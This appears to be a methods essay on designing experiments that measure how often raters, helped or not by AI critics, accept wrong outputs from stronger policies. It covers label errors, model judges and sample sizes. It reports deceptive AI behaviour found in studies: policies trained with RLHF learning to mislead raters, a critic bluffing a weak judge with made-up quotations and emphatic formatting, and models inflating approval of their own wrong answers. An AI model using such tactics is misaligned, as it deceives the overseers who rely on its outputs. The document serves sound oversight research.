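Suppose raters accept 30% of wrong outputs when working alone and 20% when assisted by a critic. Half the raters work alone first and then get the critic. The other half start with the critic and then work alone, but its critiques have taught them what to look for, so they accept only 24% without it. Averaged over both groups, the unassisted rate is 27% and the assisted rate is still 20%. The measured effect of assistance is therefore 7 points, although the true effect on fresh raters is 10. Reversing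 the order for half the raters doesn't fix this, because only one of the two orders causes the problem. The measured effect can also be too large, if raters who have relied on a critic check less carefully once it is gone.

Comparing only the first half of each rater's work removes the carry-over, but it discards half the judgments. A long break between halves may help, though raters are unlikely to forget a useful trick.

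A good compromise is to assign each rater to one arm and have them judge policies at every strength level. The main comparison, between assisted false acceptance for the weakest and strongest policies, then involves the same people. Only the comparison between arms involves different raters, and random assignment makes those groups comparable if they are large enough.

A drawback of this compromise is that raters who see a mixture of policies form one general impression of the critic, whereas raters who judged only the strongest policy might notice how often the critic fails on it. The findings of Jones and colleagues suggest that even those raters would learn little about this without feedback, so the loss is probably small.

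### A fixed critic and a critic that grows with the policy

The critic is part of the evaluator, so researchers have to decide whether it should change with the policy. A fixed critic uses the same model, instructions, and number and length of critiques at every policy strength. A matched critic improves with the policy. It might be the same model in another role, a model of the same size, or a model trained alongside the policy.

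In the next invented example, the figures are false acceptance rates among assisted raters:

| Policy | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 14% |
| Strong | 35% | 22% |

With the weak critic throughout, false acceptance rises by 15 points. With a matched critic, it rises from 20% to 22%. The two results fit together, because the upgraded critic lowers the strong policy's rate by 13 points:

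(35 − 20) − (35 − 22) = 2

Fixing the critic isolates the effect of the policy. A rise of 15 points means that raters with this particular critic accept the strong policy's errors more often. It does not show that assisted oversight is failing, because a developer with a better policy usually has a better critic as well. A fixed critic also helps little once it is no better than the rater at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The rise depends on which critic the researchers fix, and is 8 points with the strong one.

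The matched critic tests the actual proposal for overseeing stronger models. A rise of 2 points in false acceptance means that critic upgrades of this kind nearly kept pace with the policies. The stronger policies are still considerably more misleading, and false acceptance would climb if policies kept improving after critics had stopped. Only the fixed-critic results show how much the upgrades reduce false acceptance, so an experiment needs both comparisons. With five strength levels, that takes nine combinations of policy and critic instead of all 25, because one combination serves both comparisons.

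Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison in their mathematics experiment, where a policy and its critic trained together. They paired the policy from one point in training with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later. For about the first 40% of training, later policies won the judge's approval more often against a fixed critic. Later critics also lowered a fixed policy's approval rate, but only during roughly the first quarter of training. If they had paired only policies and critics from the same point in training, approval could have stayed level while both improved. To measure false acceptance, the same comparison should count only wrong solutions, since a policy can also win approval by being right.

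In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, policies that trained against frozen critics did no better than policies with no critic, so a developer may have to keep retraining the critic during training. An experimenter can still use one unchanged critic to compare the resulting policies.

A matched critic can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short replies, the critic learned to bluff by making up quotations, claiming that the policy had misread the question, and adding emphasis with bold type and capitals. This easily swayed the judge. Such a critic can lower false acceptance by getting more answers rejected, whether correct or not, so experiments also need to measure the false rejection rate for each combination.

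The form of the critiques also matters. A critique that names an input on which a program fails resembles the evidence that helped Jain and colleagues' raters, whereas one that ends with a verdict resembles the assistance they relied on too much. If stronger critics tend to state their conclusions more firmly, part of the apparent effect of strength will come from presentation. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving every critic the same template, with no verdict.

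### Model judges as substitutes for people

An AI model with fixed weights, used as the rater, avoids most of these problems. It does not learn or tire during the experiment, and it can judge the same output with and without a critique, with no memory of its earlier judgment. It is also cheap enough to run on every combination of policy and critic. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes an early example in which weak models judged the arguments of stronger ones and the researchers varied the capability gap. To make such an experiment repeatable, researchers need a model with downloadable weights, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through an online service.

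But a fixed judge can't learn to recognise new tricks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model approved 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. On a smaller sample, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 65% before training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%, going from the lowest of the three model sizes to the highest.

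Models from other companies that had played no part in the 4-billion-parameter model's training also came to accept more of its wrong answers: Llama's false acceptance rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. Zhou then formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three agreed, but its false acceptance still rose from 44% to 55%. A person who reworked the sums might have caught many of the wrong answers, so a steep rise among model judges doesn't imply an equally steep rise among people.

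Better instructions can make a model judge much more accurate. A judge told to rework the problem still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but the same judge accepted only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The more accurate judge is useful for training, but it would be a poor substitute for a hurried rater who can't solve the problem. A substitute should make mistakes on the same outputs as people do, so researchers should choose the judge whose verdicts on wrong outputs best match those of human raters, even if another judge is more accurate.

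A match at one strength level may not hold at another. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but estimates that assumed shared error rates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another.

To calibrate a model judge for an experiment on policy strength, researchers should have people and the model judge the same wrong outputs under the same conditions. These outputs should be randomly sampled from the weakest policy, the strongest and at least one in between. The researchers then compare the human and model false acceptance rates on the logit scale at each level of strength. If the difference stays about the same, they can use the model judge to estimate the human rate at levels that people didn't judge. If the model's rate climbs from 40% to 70% while the human rate goes from 30% to 32%, the model's curve doesn't show how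 human false acceptance changes with policy strength.

At the levels where people did judge a sample, the model's verdicts can still make the estimate more precise. Fiedler recommends a method for estimating accuracy that adapts easily to false acceptance. Let *H* be the share of sampled wrong outputs that people accept, *M*<sub>sample</sub> the share of the same outputs that the model accepts, and *M*<sub>all</sub> the share it accepts of all the wrong outputs at that level. The estimate of the human rate is

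*H* + *λ*(*M*<sub>all</sub> − *M*<sub>sample</sub>)

Suppose people accept 45% of the sample and the model accepts 64% of it, but the model accepts only 60% of all the wrong outputs. This suggests that the sampled outputs were slightly more convincing than average, so with *λ* = 0.5 the estimate falls to 43%. The weight *λ* depends on how closely the model's verdicts follow people's. If the verdicts are unrelated, *λ* is zero and the estimate relies on people alone, so a poor model judge has little effect on the estimate's accuracy.

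The assisted arm needs its own calibration, because a critique may affect a model judge differently from a human rater. A judge that matches unassisted raters well could therefore still misestimate the effect of assistance. For instance, two of Elasky and colleagues' model judges largely stopped checking answers once they had a critic, and nobody knows whether human raters would do so to the same degree.

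Human judgments are most valuable for the strongest policy, because its errors differ most from those researchers used to choose the model judge and its false acceptance rate largely determines whether the assisted curve appears to rise.

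## Where the gold labels come from

A gold label has to be more reliable than the raters it is used to score, including raters assisted by a critic. Otherwise, when an assisted rater accepts an output that was labelled as wrong, the label may be mistaken. Label errors must also affect weak and strong policies equally, or a change in label accuracy will look like a change in how well the raters judge.

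Using the same labelling method for every policy does not ensure that false acceptance rates are comparable, because the share of outputs labelled wrong that are actually correct can grow as policies improve.

### How label errors create a trend

Suppose raters accept 30% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, whichever policy produced them. The gold labels come from tests that fail every wrong output but also fail 5% of correct ones. The counts below are per 100 outputs.

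| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 10 |
| Correct outputs that fail the tests | 3 | 4.5 |
| All outputs labelled wrong | 43 | 14.5 |
| Outputs labelled wrong that raters accept | 12 + 2.7 = 14.7 | 3 + 4.05 = 7.05 |
| Measured false acceptance | 34% | 49% |
| True false acceptance | 30% | 30% |

The rise from 34% to 49% is an artefact. Correct outputs make up 7% of the weaker policy's apparent errors and 31% of the stronger policy's, and raters rightly accept most of them. If *q* is the share of outputs that are correct, *r* the share of correct outputs that fail the tests, and *F* and *H* the shares of wrong and correct outputs that raters accept, the measured rate is

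[(1 − *q*)*F* + *qrH*] / [(1 − *q*) + *qr*]

As *q* approaches 100%, this approaches *H*. For a policy that is wrong 1% of the time, the measured rate in the example is 80%.

The same labels make a critic look worse than it is. Suppose critiques lower the true false-acceptance rate to 20% for both policies and leave *H* at 90%. The measured assisted rate rises from 25% for the weaker policy to 42% for the stronger one, and the measured assistance effect shrinks from 9 points to 7. A researcher would conclude that the critic helps less with the stronger policy, although it helps equally with both. Failing 5% of correct outputs distorts the results this much because 5% is large compared with the stronger policy's 10% of wrong outputs. If the tests failed only 0.5% of correct outputs, the measured unassisted rates would be 30% and 33%.

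### Errors that pass the tests

Weak tests have the opposite effect. Suppose raters accept 10% of outputs with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden ones. Out of every 100 outputs, the weaker policy writes 36 with obvious errors and 4 with hidden ones, and the stronger policy writes 5 of each. The actual false acceptance rate therefore rises from 18% to 50%. If the tests catch every obvious error and miss every hidden one, only outputs with obvious errors count as wrong, and the measured rate is 10% for both policies.

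This can easily happen when the tests check the same things as the raters. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must fix a reported problem in real Python software. In one task, the agent's code had to pass a database password to a function that takes only text. The tests tried only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that break when the password is a number. A rater with ten minutes would probably try a text password too.

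Yu and colleagues used language models to write plausible but wrong patches, then tests that catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. Some of these rejections may be mistaken. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution. Making tests stricter can therefore replace false acceptances with false rejections.

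### Five sources of labels

| Source | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests or exact answers | Writing and checking the tests | Fails correct outputs over unstated details, or passes hidden errors |
| Experts without a time limit | Skilled work on every output | Misses some of the errors that raters miss |
| Planted flaws | A writer's time for each flaw | The flaws differ from the policy's own |
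| Information withheld from the rater | Little, if a suitable dataset exists | Exaggerates the value of a critic who has the information |
| A larger model | Computing time | Repeats errors in the data it learned from |

**Tests and exact answers** cost almost nothing per output once they exist. Elasky and colleagues used them for programs and puzzles, but left mathematics out of their main experiments because a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument for it is sound. In one trial debate, the policy reached the right number through a crucial step that the critic accepted without checking. If a rater had rejected that solution because the step was unsupported, the rejection would have counted as false under the answer key.

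**Experts** can consider things that no test covers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would accept them. This standard is realistic, but a maintainer may ask for changes to code that works, so "would not merge" doesn't always mean "wrong". Reviewers can also miss errors even when they take a long time, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did with many planted bugs.

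**Planted flaws** give near-certain labels for wrong outputs because the writer knows what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues used misleading summaries in this way. But McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's code. They suggest training models to insert subtle bugs that resemble natural ones. Human-written flaws also stay the same as the policy changes, so they are more useful for checking whether raters have changed between sessions than for measuring the effect of policy strength.

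Some experiments **withhold information** from raters that the labelers have. In some debate experiments, judges answered questions about a story from the QuALITY dataset without seeing it, while the labels came from people who had read it. These labels can be equally good for weak and strong policies. But Elasky and colleagues note in their review of this work that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the story, which suggests that part of the benefit came from quoting it. Such experiments measure how much debate helps raters who lack the evidence, whereas stronger policies may produce work that raters can read in full and still not understand.

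### What audits of test suites found

Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description does not include, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

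The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems. If the other 362 had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected. That is still more than the 5–10% the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now marks the benchmark as flawed. The difficult problems matter most for measuring false acceptance because they supply most of a strong policy's apparent errors. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so many of those failures may have been correct solutions.

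A policy's training data can also affect label errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it knew about a parameter from the software's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not ask for it. A policy with this knowledge passes an unfair test that an equally capable policy without it would fail.

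OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault engineers chose most often was overly weak tests, so the benchmark has both kinds of label error. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a Datacurve audit in which SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve promotes a rival benchmark, so it has an interest in the result. With error rates of this size, measured false acceptance in the first example would rise from 47% to 72%, even though the true rate would stay at 30%.

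Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python exercises with an average of 5.6 tests each. Language models read each exercise's description, tests and reference solution, along with a debate about it, and flagged 646 exercises (57%). The most common fault, recorded 552 times, was an ambiguous description. There were also 358 cases of tests that crashed or required something impossible, and 243 of tests that accepted trivial programs. In one exercise, the description says a date range includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test requires nine. Both models in the debate wrote programs that return ten, which the judge accepted but the test rejected.

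People checked little of this audit. The pipeline found nine of ten faults publicly reported by users, which suggests that it misses few real faults but doesn't show how many of its flags are false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) describes a separate check that removed only 6.1% of BigCodeBench's questions for unclear input and output or errors in the tests. Much of the difference probably comes from how much ambiguity each team tolerated.

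Faulty labels may also distort the comparison between assisted and unassisted raters. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, judges accepted 30% of the answers labelled wrong when they saw only the answer, and 90% after a debate. Elasky and colleagues attribute this gap to faults in the descriptions and tests. In a debate, the policy can truthfully defend a program that follows the description but fails the tests, and a judge who rightly accepts that program is counted as deceived.

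A benchmark's overall score can hide these problems. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes an audit that repaired a benchmark's descriptions, reference solutions and tests, then graded the same programs again. Of 1,890 labels, 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the number of passing programs rose by only four even though 9% of the labels changed.

### Gold judges that learned from ratings

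A larger model can label essays and stories, for which nobody can write tests. Raychev and colleagues used such a model to produce the gold ratings in their training curves. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the votes, which are a noisy measure of quality. More importantly, the researchers did not compare its ratings with people's on stories written by optimised policies, the outputs it had to rate.

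They did try a different judge, Qwen3-235B, on 80 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from a policy trained against an answer-only judge and one from a policy trained against a reasoning judge. Qwen3-235B preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, which is inconclusive. The gold judge's Elo ratings, converted into win rates, would predict about 60. Those ratings are uncertain enough that the two judges do not clearly contradict each other, but the check does not support a gap as large as the gold judge found. Both judges also belong to the Qwen3 family, so even close agreement might have reflected shared preferences.

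Gold ratings were also high despite an obvious defect. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy's highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time has little chance of noticing the repetition.

Training a gold model on human ratings creates a more basic problem for measuring false acceptance. If the model perfectly predicts what most raters would decide, it labels any error that fools most raters as correct, and that error is left out of the calculation. Fewer than half of raters accept any output the model labels wrong, so measured false acceptance stays below 50% however misleading the policy becomes. In the example with obvious and hidden errors, it would be 10% for both policies. More ratings or a larger model would only bring the labels closer to the majority's decisions. Gao and colleagues' synthetic set-up therefore needs separate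 correctness labels before it can measure false acceptance.

A model trained on flawed labels can miss many of the errors in them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, compares a human review with an automatic search for label errors that used a model trained on the labels under review. The automatic search estimated that 2–6% of the labels were wrong and found at most 23% of the wrong ones. The reviewers found wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8% of pages, but their work took seven people about two years. A larger model may not do better, since *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a finding that higher-capacity models reproduce systematic label errors from their training data.

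### Checking and correcting the labels

Researchers can remove much of the bias without checking every label. In the first example, the outputs that cause the most bias are those that raters accept but that fail the tests, about 15 per 100 for the weaker policy and 7 for the stronger. If an expert relabels these correctly, measured false acceptance becomes 29.8% (12/40.3) for the weaker policy and 28.7% (3/10.45) for the stronger.

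An expert who misses a hidden error will relabel a wrong output as correct, and a real false acceptance won't be counted. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a rule that reduces this risk. Claude and GPT models audited 2,265 programming tasks and had to reproduce every error they suspected by running code. They had to produce an alternative fix that the tests rejected to show that the tests were too strict, or a counterexample on which a patch failed to show that the patch was wrong. Someone still has to decide whether the alternative fix meets the task description, but that is a narrower question than whether a whole program is correct.

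Auditors should also sample the failed outputs that raters rejected and the passed outputs that raters accepted. Errors that both the tests and the raters miss appear only among the accepted passes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) similarly scores tests on both how many wrong patches they reject and how many correct ones they accept. The audit has to cover every strength level and both arms, and auditors should not know which policy wrote an output or what the rater decided. In its SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had engineers judge each task themselves before they saw the automated analysis.

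A second source of labels helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Hidden tests and expert reviewers are a good combination, because an expert can see that a function's name doesn't matter, and a test can run an input the expert never considered. Two test suites based on the same reference solution may share its peculiarities. When the sources disagree about an output, a third reviewer should decide, because discarding such outputs would remove many of the hidden errors that the experiment is meant to study.

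The labels also have to be independent of the critic. Marro and colleagues count an answer as correct if no critic makes an objection that adjudicators uphold. This is a practical way to rank models without an answer key, but a wrong answer would count as correct if every critic missed the error. Critics from the same group would therefore seem to catch every error.

Researchers can correct statistically for errors that remain. Suppose *k* of *n* outputs fail the tests, the tests fail a share *r* of correct outputs, and they pass a share *m* of wrong ones. The estimated number of wrong outputs is

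*W* = (*k* − *rn*) / (1 − *r* − *m*)

This is a form of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI raters. To estimate false acceptance, researchers use it twice, once on all outputs and once on the accepted ones. For the stronger policy in the first example, *r* is 5% and *m* is zero. Of all 100 outputs, 14.5 fail, so *W* = (14.5 − 5)/0.95 = 10. Raters accept 84 outputs, of which 7.05 fail, so *W* = (7.05 − 4.2)/0.95 = 3. Corrected false acceptance is 3/10, or 30%.

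The second step assumes that the tests have the same error rates on outputs that raters accept as on the rest. If the tests and raters tend to miss the same errors, *m* is higher among accepted outputs, and researchers have to estimate it separately for those outputs. Error rates can also differ between policies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures an AI classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments, uses them to correct the classifier's results for 65,704 pairs, and states that this assumes constant error rates. Fiedler also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

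Even with a large denominator, the correction is least precise for strong policies. If researchers estimate *r* as 6% when it is really 5%, they get a corrected false acceptance rate of 29% instead of 30% for the weaker policy, and 24% instead of 30% for the stronger one. Raters would then seem to improve as policies got stronger.

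## How many judgments are needed, and a complete design

If an experiment collects too few judgments, a critic that keeps up with stronger policies and one that falls behind can produce the same results. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means they will detect a difference of a chosen size 80% of the time if it exists, and report a difference 5% of the time if there is none.

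### From one difference to a change in a difference

The simplest comparison is between two false acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. If each wrong output gets one judgment, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

wrong outputs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much single verdicts vary. To tell 30% from 40%, they add up to 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.45/0.01, or about 353 per arm.

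Testing whether the assistance effect changes with policy strength takes four groups, or cells: unassisted and assisted raters at low and at high strength. All four rates add noise, so the brackets now contain four terms. The denominator is the square of the change in the assistance effect. Suppose critiques lower false acceptance from 30% to 20% for a weak policy, and unassisted raters accept 45% of a strong policy's wrong outputs.

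| Assistance effect at high strength | Assisted rate at high strength | Change in effect | Wrong outputs per cell | Judgments in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 55% | 20 points | 170 | 680 |
| Gone | 45% | 10 points | 680 | 2,700 |
| Halved | 40% | 5 points | 2,700 | 10,800 |

In statistics, an interaction is an effect that depends on another factor. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into the same three shapes, because the shape largely determines the sample size needed. Critics that gradually fall behind would produce the shape in the last row, which requires the largest sample.

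Detecting the 10-point effect for the weak policy alone takes about 580 judgments, and detecting that it has halved takes about 19 times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains most of this ratio. In a balanced experiment, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so detecting it takes 16 times the sample. The ratio here is about 19 because verdicts vary more when rates are near 50%.

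If a team has shown that critiques help with a weak policy and then runs a second experiment that adds a strong policy, it needs more judgments per cell than before. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates that if the first experiment had 80% power, a second with the same number of participants per cell has 51% power to detect that the effect shrinks, even if the effect disappears completely. If the effect falls by 70%, the second experiment needs four times as many participants per cell to reach 80% power.

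The blog also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another is not. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking project, evidence from the AI assistant significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences in one wave (*p* = 0.023) but not in a later one (*p* = 0.647). Comparing these *p*-values does not test whether the benefit fell.

The most important comparison, whether assisted false acceptance rises with policy strength, needs only two cells. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 wrong outputs in each. If the optimistic view is right, though, there is little or no rise, and a non-significant result is weak evidence for that. To test for it, researchers should choose the largest rise they would tolerate and check whether the upper end of the 95% interval for the rise falls below it. If the true rate is 20% in both cells,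 ruling out a rise of 10 points takes about 250 wrong outputs per cell, and ruling out 5 points takes about 1,000.

### What raises the number and what lowers it

These figures count only wrong outputs, and strong policies produce few of them. A policy that is right 90% of the time must produce about 6,800 outputs to yield 680 wrong ones. Automatic tests can find the wrong outputs with little effort, but experts may have to check many of the labels. Harder problems help by raising the share of wrong outputs, as long as the strongest policy can still solve some of them.

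Raters also need to see correct outputs, or they would soon learn to reject everything. At ten minutes each, 2,700 judgments of wrong outputs take 450 hours. Adding an equal number of correct outputs raises the total to 900 hours, six times as long as Wen and colleagues' entire human study.

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but some raters are more lenient than others. If each rater judges *m* outputs from one cell and verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of judgments must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so each cell needs about 1,330 judgments instead of 680. Having each rater judge outputs from both the weak and the strong policy avoids much of this increase, because a lenient rater accepts more from both and the leniency cancels in the comparison. The rest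 of the increase comes from differences between raters in how much more often they wrongly accept the strong policy's outputs than the weak policy's.

Questions can form clusters too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. For RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%. A reading experiment on false acceptance should therefore use many passages with few questions on each.

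Analysts often neglect such dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. A researcher who planned an experiment with these standard errors would need about three to six times as many judgments as expected.

Using the same outputs in both arms reduces the number of judgments needed. Some wrong outputs are convincing with or without a critique, so verdicts on the same output tend to agree even when they come from different raters. This shared variation cancels when researchers compare the arms output by output. If the verdicts have a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the requirement by roughly 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.4, the 680 wrong outputs per cell fall to about 408 and the 450 hours to about 270. Wen and colleagues found a correlation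 of 0.63 between raters, but they included correct programs, which raters tend to agree about for a different reason, so the correlation for wrong programs alone is probably lower.

(Miller recommends pairing for comparisons of two models on the same questions. A worked example in the paper puts the saving at a third when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's own formula gives a half. This lowers the number of questions in a later example from 969 to about 727.)

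Researchers can also have several people judge each output. If the chance of acceptance is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across wrong outputs, Miller's formulas imply that a second rater per output reduces the variance by a third. A cell would then need fewer wrong outputs (about 450 instead of 680) but more judgments (about 910 instead of 680). Extra raters are therefore worthwhile only when wrong outputs, or reliable labels for them, are harder to obtain than judgments.

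### How precise the published results are

Wen and colleagues' false acceptance rates come only from questions that both versions of their policy got wrong, and their sampling left about 100 of these in each setting. If one rater judged each output, the 95% intervals are:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41% (31–51%) | 65% (56–74%) | 24 (11–38) |
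| Reading, general | 47% (37–56%) | 70% (61–79%) | 24 (10–37) |
| Programming | 30% (21–39%) | 48% (38–58%) | 18 (5–32) |

All three increases are too large to attribute to chance in sampling outputs, but their sizes are uncertain. The increase for programs could be anywhere from 5 to 32 points. These intervals treat verdicts as independent, although only ten people judged the programs.

Wen and colleagues also ran a test that treated each rater as one observation, comparing each person's overall error rate before and after RLHF. The *p*-value was 0.003 for both reading experiments and 0.049 for programming. The overall error rate for programs rose by 14.4 percentage points. If the average rise across raters was about the same, the programming test implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 29 points. Adding raters would have narrowed this interval more than adding programs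 per rater.

An experiment of this size would be far too small to study critiques. With 100 wrong outputs in each of four cells, researchers could detect, with 80% power, only changes in the assistance effect of about 26 percentage points or more. Critiques would have to go from very useful to useless before the experiment could reliably detect a decline.

Elasky and colleagues could afford a larger sample because they used AI judges. In the two pairings where they detected no difference from debate, the standard errors were about 1.2 and 1.7 points of macro-F1. They calculated that their 976 programming problems gave 80% power to detect gains of about 3.3 and 4.6 points, so they concluded only that any benefit from debate was no larger than roughly 3 to 5 points.

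Their 120 logic puzzles gave much less precise results. The intervals for the two gains ran from 6.1 to 22.7 points and from 6.2 to 25.8, so the experiment had 80% power only for gains of at least about 12 and 14 points. If a stronger policy had cut either gain in half, an experiment of this size would have detected the remaining benefit less than 40% of the time. False acceptance is even harder to measure because it uses only the wrong answers, and the Opus pairing had 47. The judge's false acceptance was 8.5 points higher with one critique than with none, but the margin of error was about 20 points if the verdicts are treated as unpaired.

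### Why checkpoints and training runs both need replication

Two strength levels can show that false acceptance rises, but not whether it levels off early in training or jumps near the end. A late jump would give a developer who plans to train longer much more reason to worry than an early plateau would.

Using more levels makes the estimate of the slope less precise. If the true relationship is a straight line, spreading the judgments evenly over five levels gives the estimate twice the variance it would have with all the judgments at the two ends. A reasonable compromise is to put most of the judgments at the ends and the rest in between.

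Judging more outputs does not reduce the error from chance differences between training runs. Two runs can start from the same model with the same settings, yet diverge because random sampling produces different outputs early on. One policy may learn a trick that fools raters while the other does not. In the reading experiment that *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examines, each trained policy nearly always chose one letter, and which letter it chose was presumably due to chance in training.

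Suppose the false acceptance rate at the end of training varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The rise measured in a single run can then differ from the training method's average rise by 10 points, even if people judge a million outputs from that run. Averaging six independent runs reduces this margin to about 4 points. Five checkpoints from one run cannot replace the other five runs, because they all share that run's random variation.

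The same problem applies to model size. Three sizes from one model family give only three data points on the effect of size, however many outputs each model produces, and any of the three may be unusual. Few research teams can train large models from scratch several times, so testing a second model family is the most practical check.

### A complete design

The following experiment uses programming problems with hidden tests, and experts check the labels. The researchers first confirm that the policies receive complete problem descriptions and have enough room to write complete programs.

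**Policies.** The researchers take three sizes of model from one family with downloadable weights, for example about 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They train each size with two rewards. One imitates unassisted raters, and the other imitates raters who have the critic, so that the critic is tested fairly. As a control, they also train the largest model on the true test results. They do six independent runs per reward for the largest model and two per reward for each smaller one. They save five checkpoints from each run, including the starting point, evenly spaced in the square root of the KL distance.

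The design has three arms. Raters in the first have no critic. Raters in the second have a fixed critic, the one made for the smallest policy at its starting point. Raters in the third have a matched critic, which is the same size as the policy and has been retrained on outputs from the policy's current checkpoint. All critics use the same template, and their critiques contain no verdict.

AI judges rate every cell first, because human judgments of the wrong outputs alone would take 5,100 hours for each of the two rewards based on ratings. Each reward has 45 cells (three sizes, five checkpoints and three arms), with 680 wrong outputs per cell. When a judge answers without reasoning, Miller recommends reducing noise by using the probability it gives to each answer rather than a single sampled answer. For judges that reason first, researchers can average several verdicts. Miller also advises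 against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, because this would change the behaviour under study.

The AI verdicts help the researchers decide which intermediate checkpoint people should judge. The most informative checkpoint is probably the one where the assisted curve departs furthest from a straight line. The researchers also use the AI verdicts to estimate how much runs differ and how strongly verdicts on the same output agree, since both affect the sample size. People judge the weakest and strongest policies whatever the AI verdicts are, because the AI judges may miss a difference that matters to people. People also judge new outputs, because a checkpoint chosen for its striking result will often look less striking when measured again.

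**Human judgments.** People judge these policies:

| Policy | Training reward | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, starting point | None yet | All three |
| Largest, starting point | None yet | All three |
| Largest, last checkpoint | Imitates unassisted raters | All three |
| Largest, last checkpoint | Imitates raters with the matched critic | All three |
| Largest, intermediate checkpoint | Imitates raters with the matched critic | All three |
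| Largest, last checkpoint | True test results | No critic |

The first two policies show the effect of size before any optimisation, and the others show the effect of optimising the largest model.

This makes 16 cells. Each has 700 wrong and 700 correct outputs, so people make 22,400 judgments, which take about 3,700 hours at ten minutes each. Jain and colleagues sought 3,200 hours of rating for the four conditions in their last wave. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for a fully confident and correct verdict on a program. At their rates, the judgments would cost at most about $200,000. The ratings used to train the reward models would cost extra.

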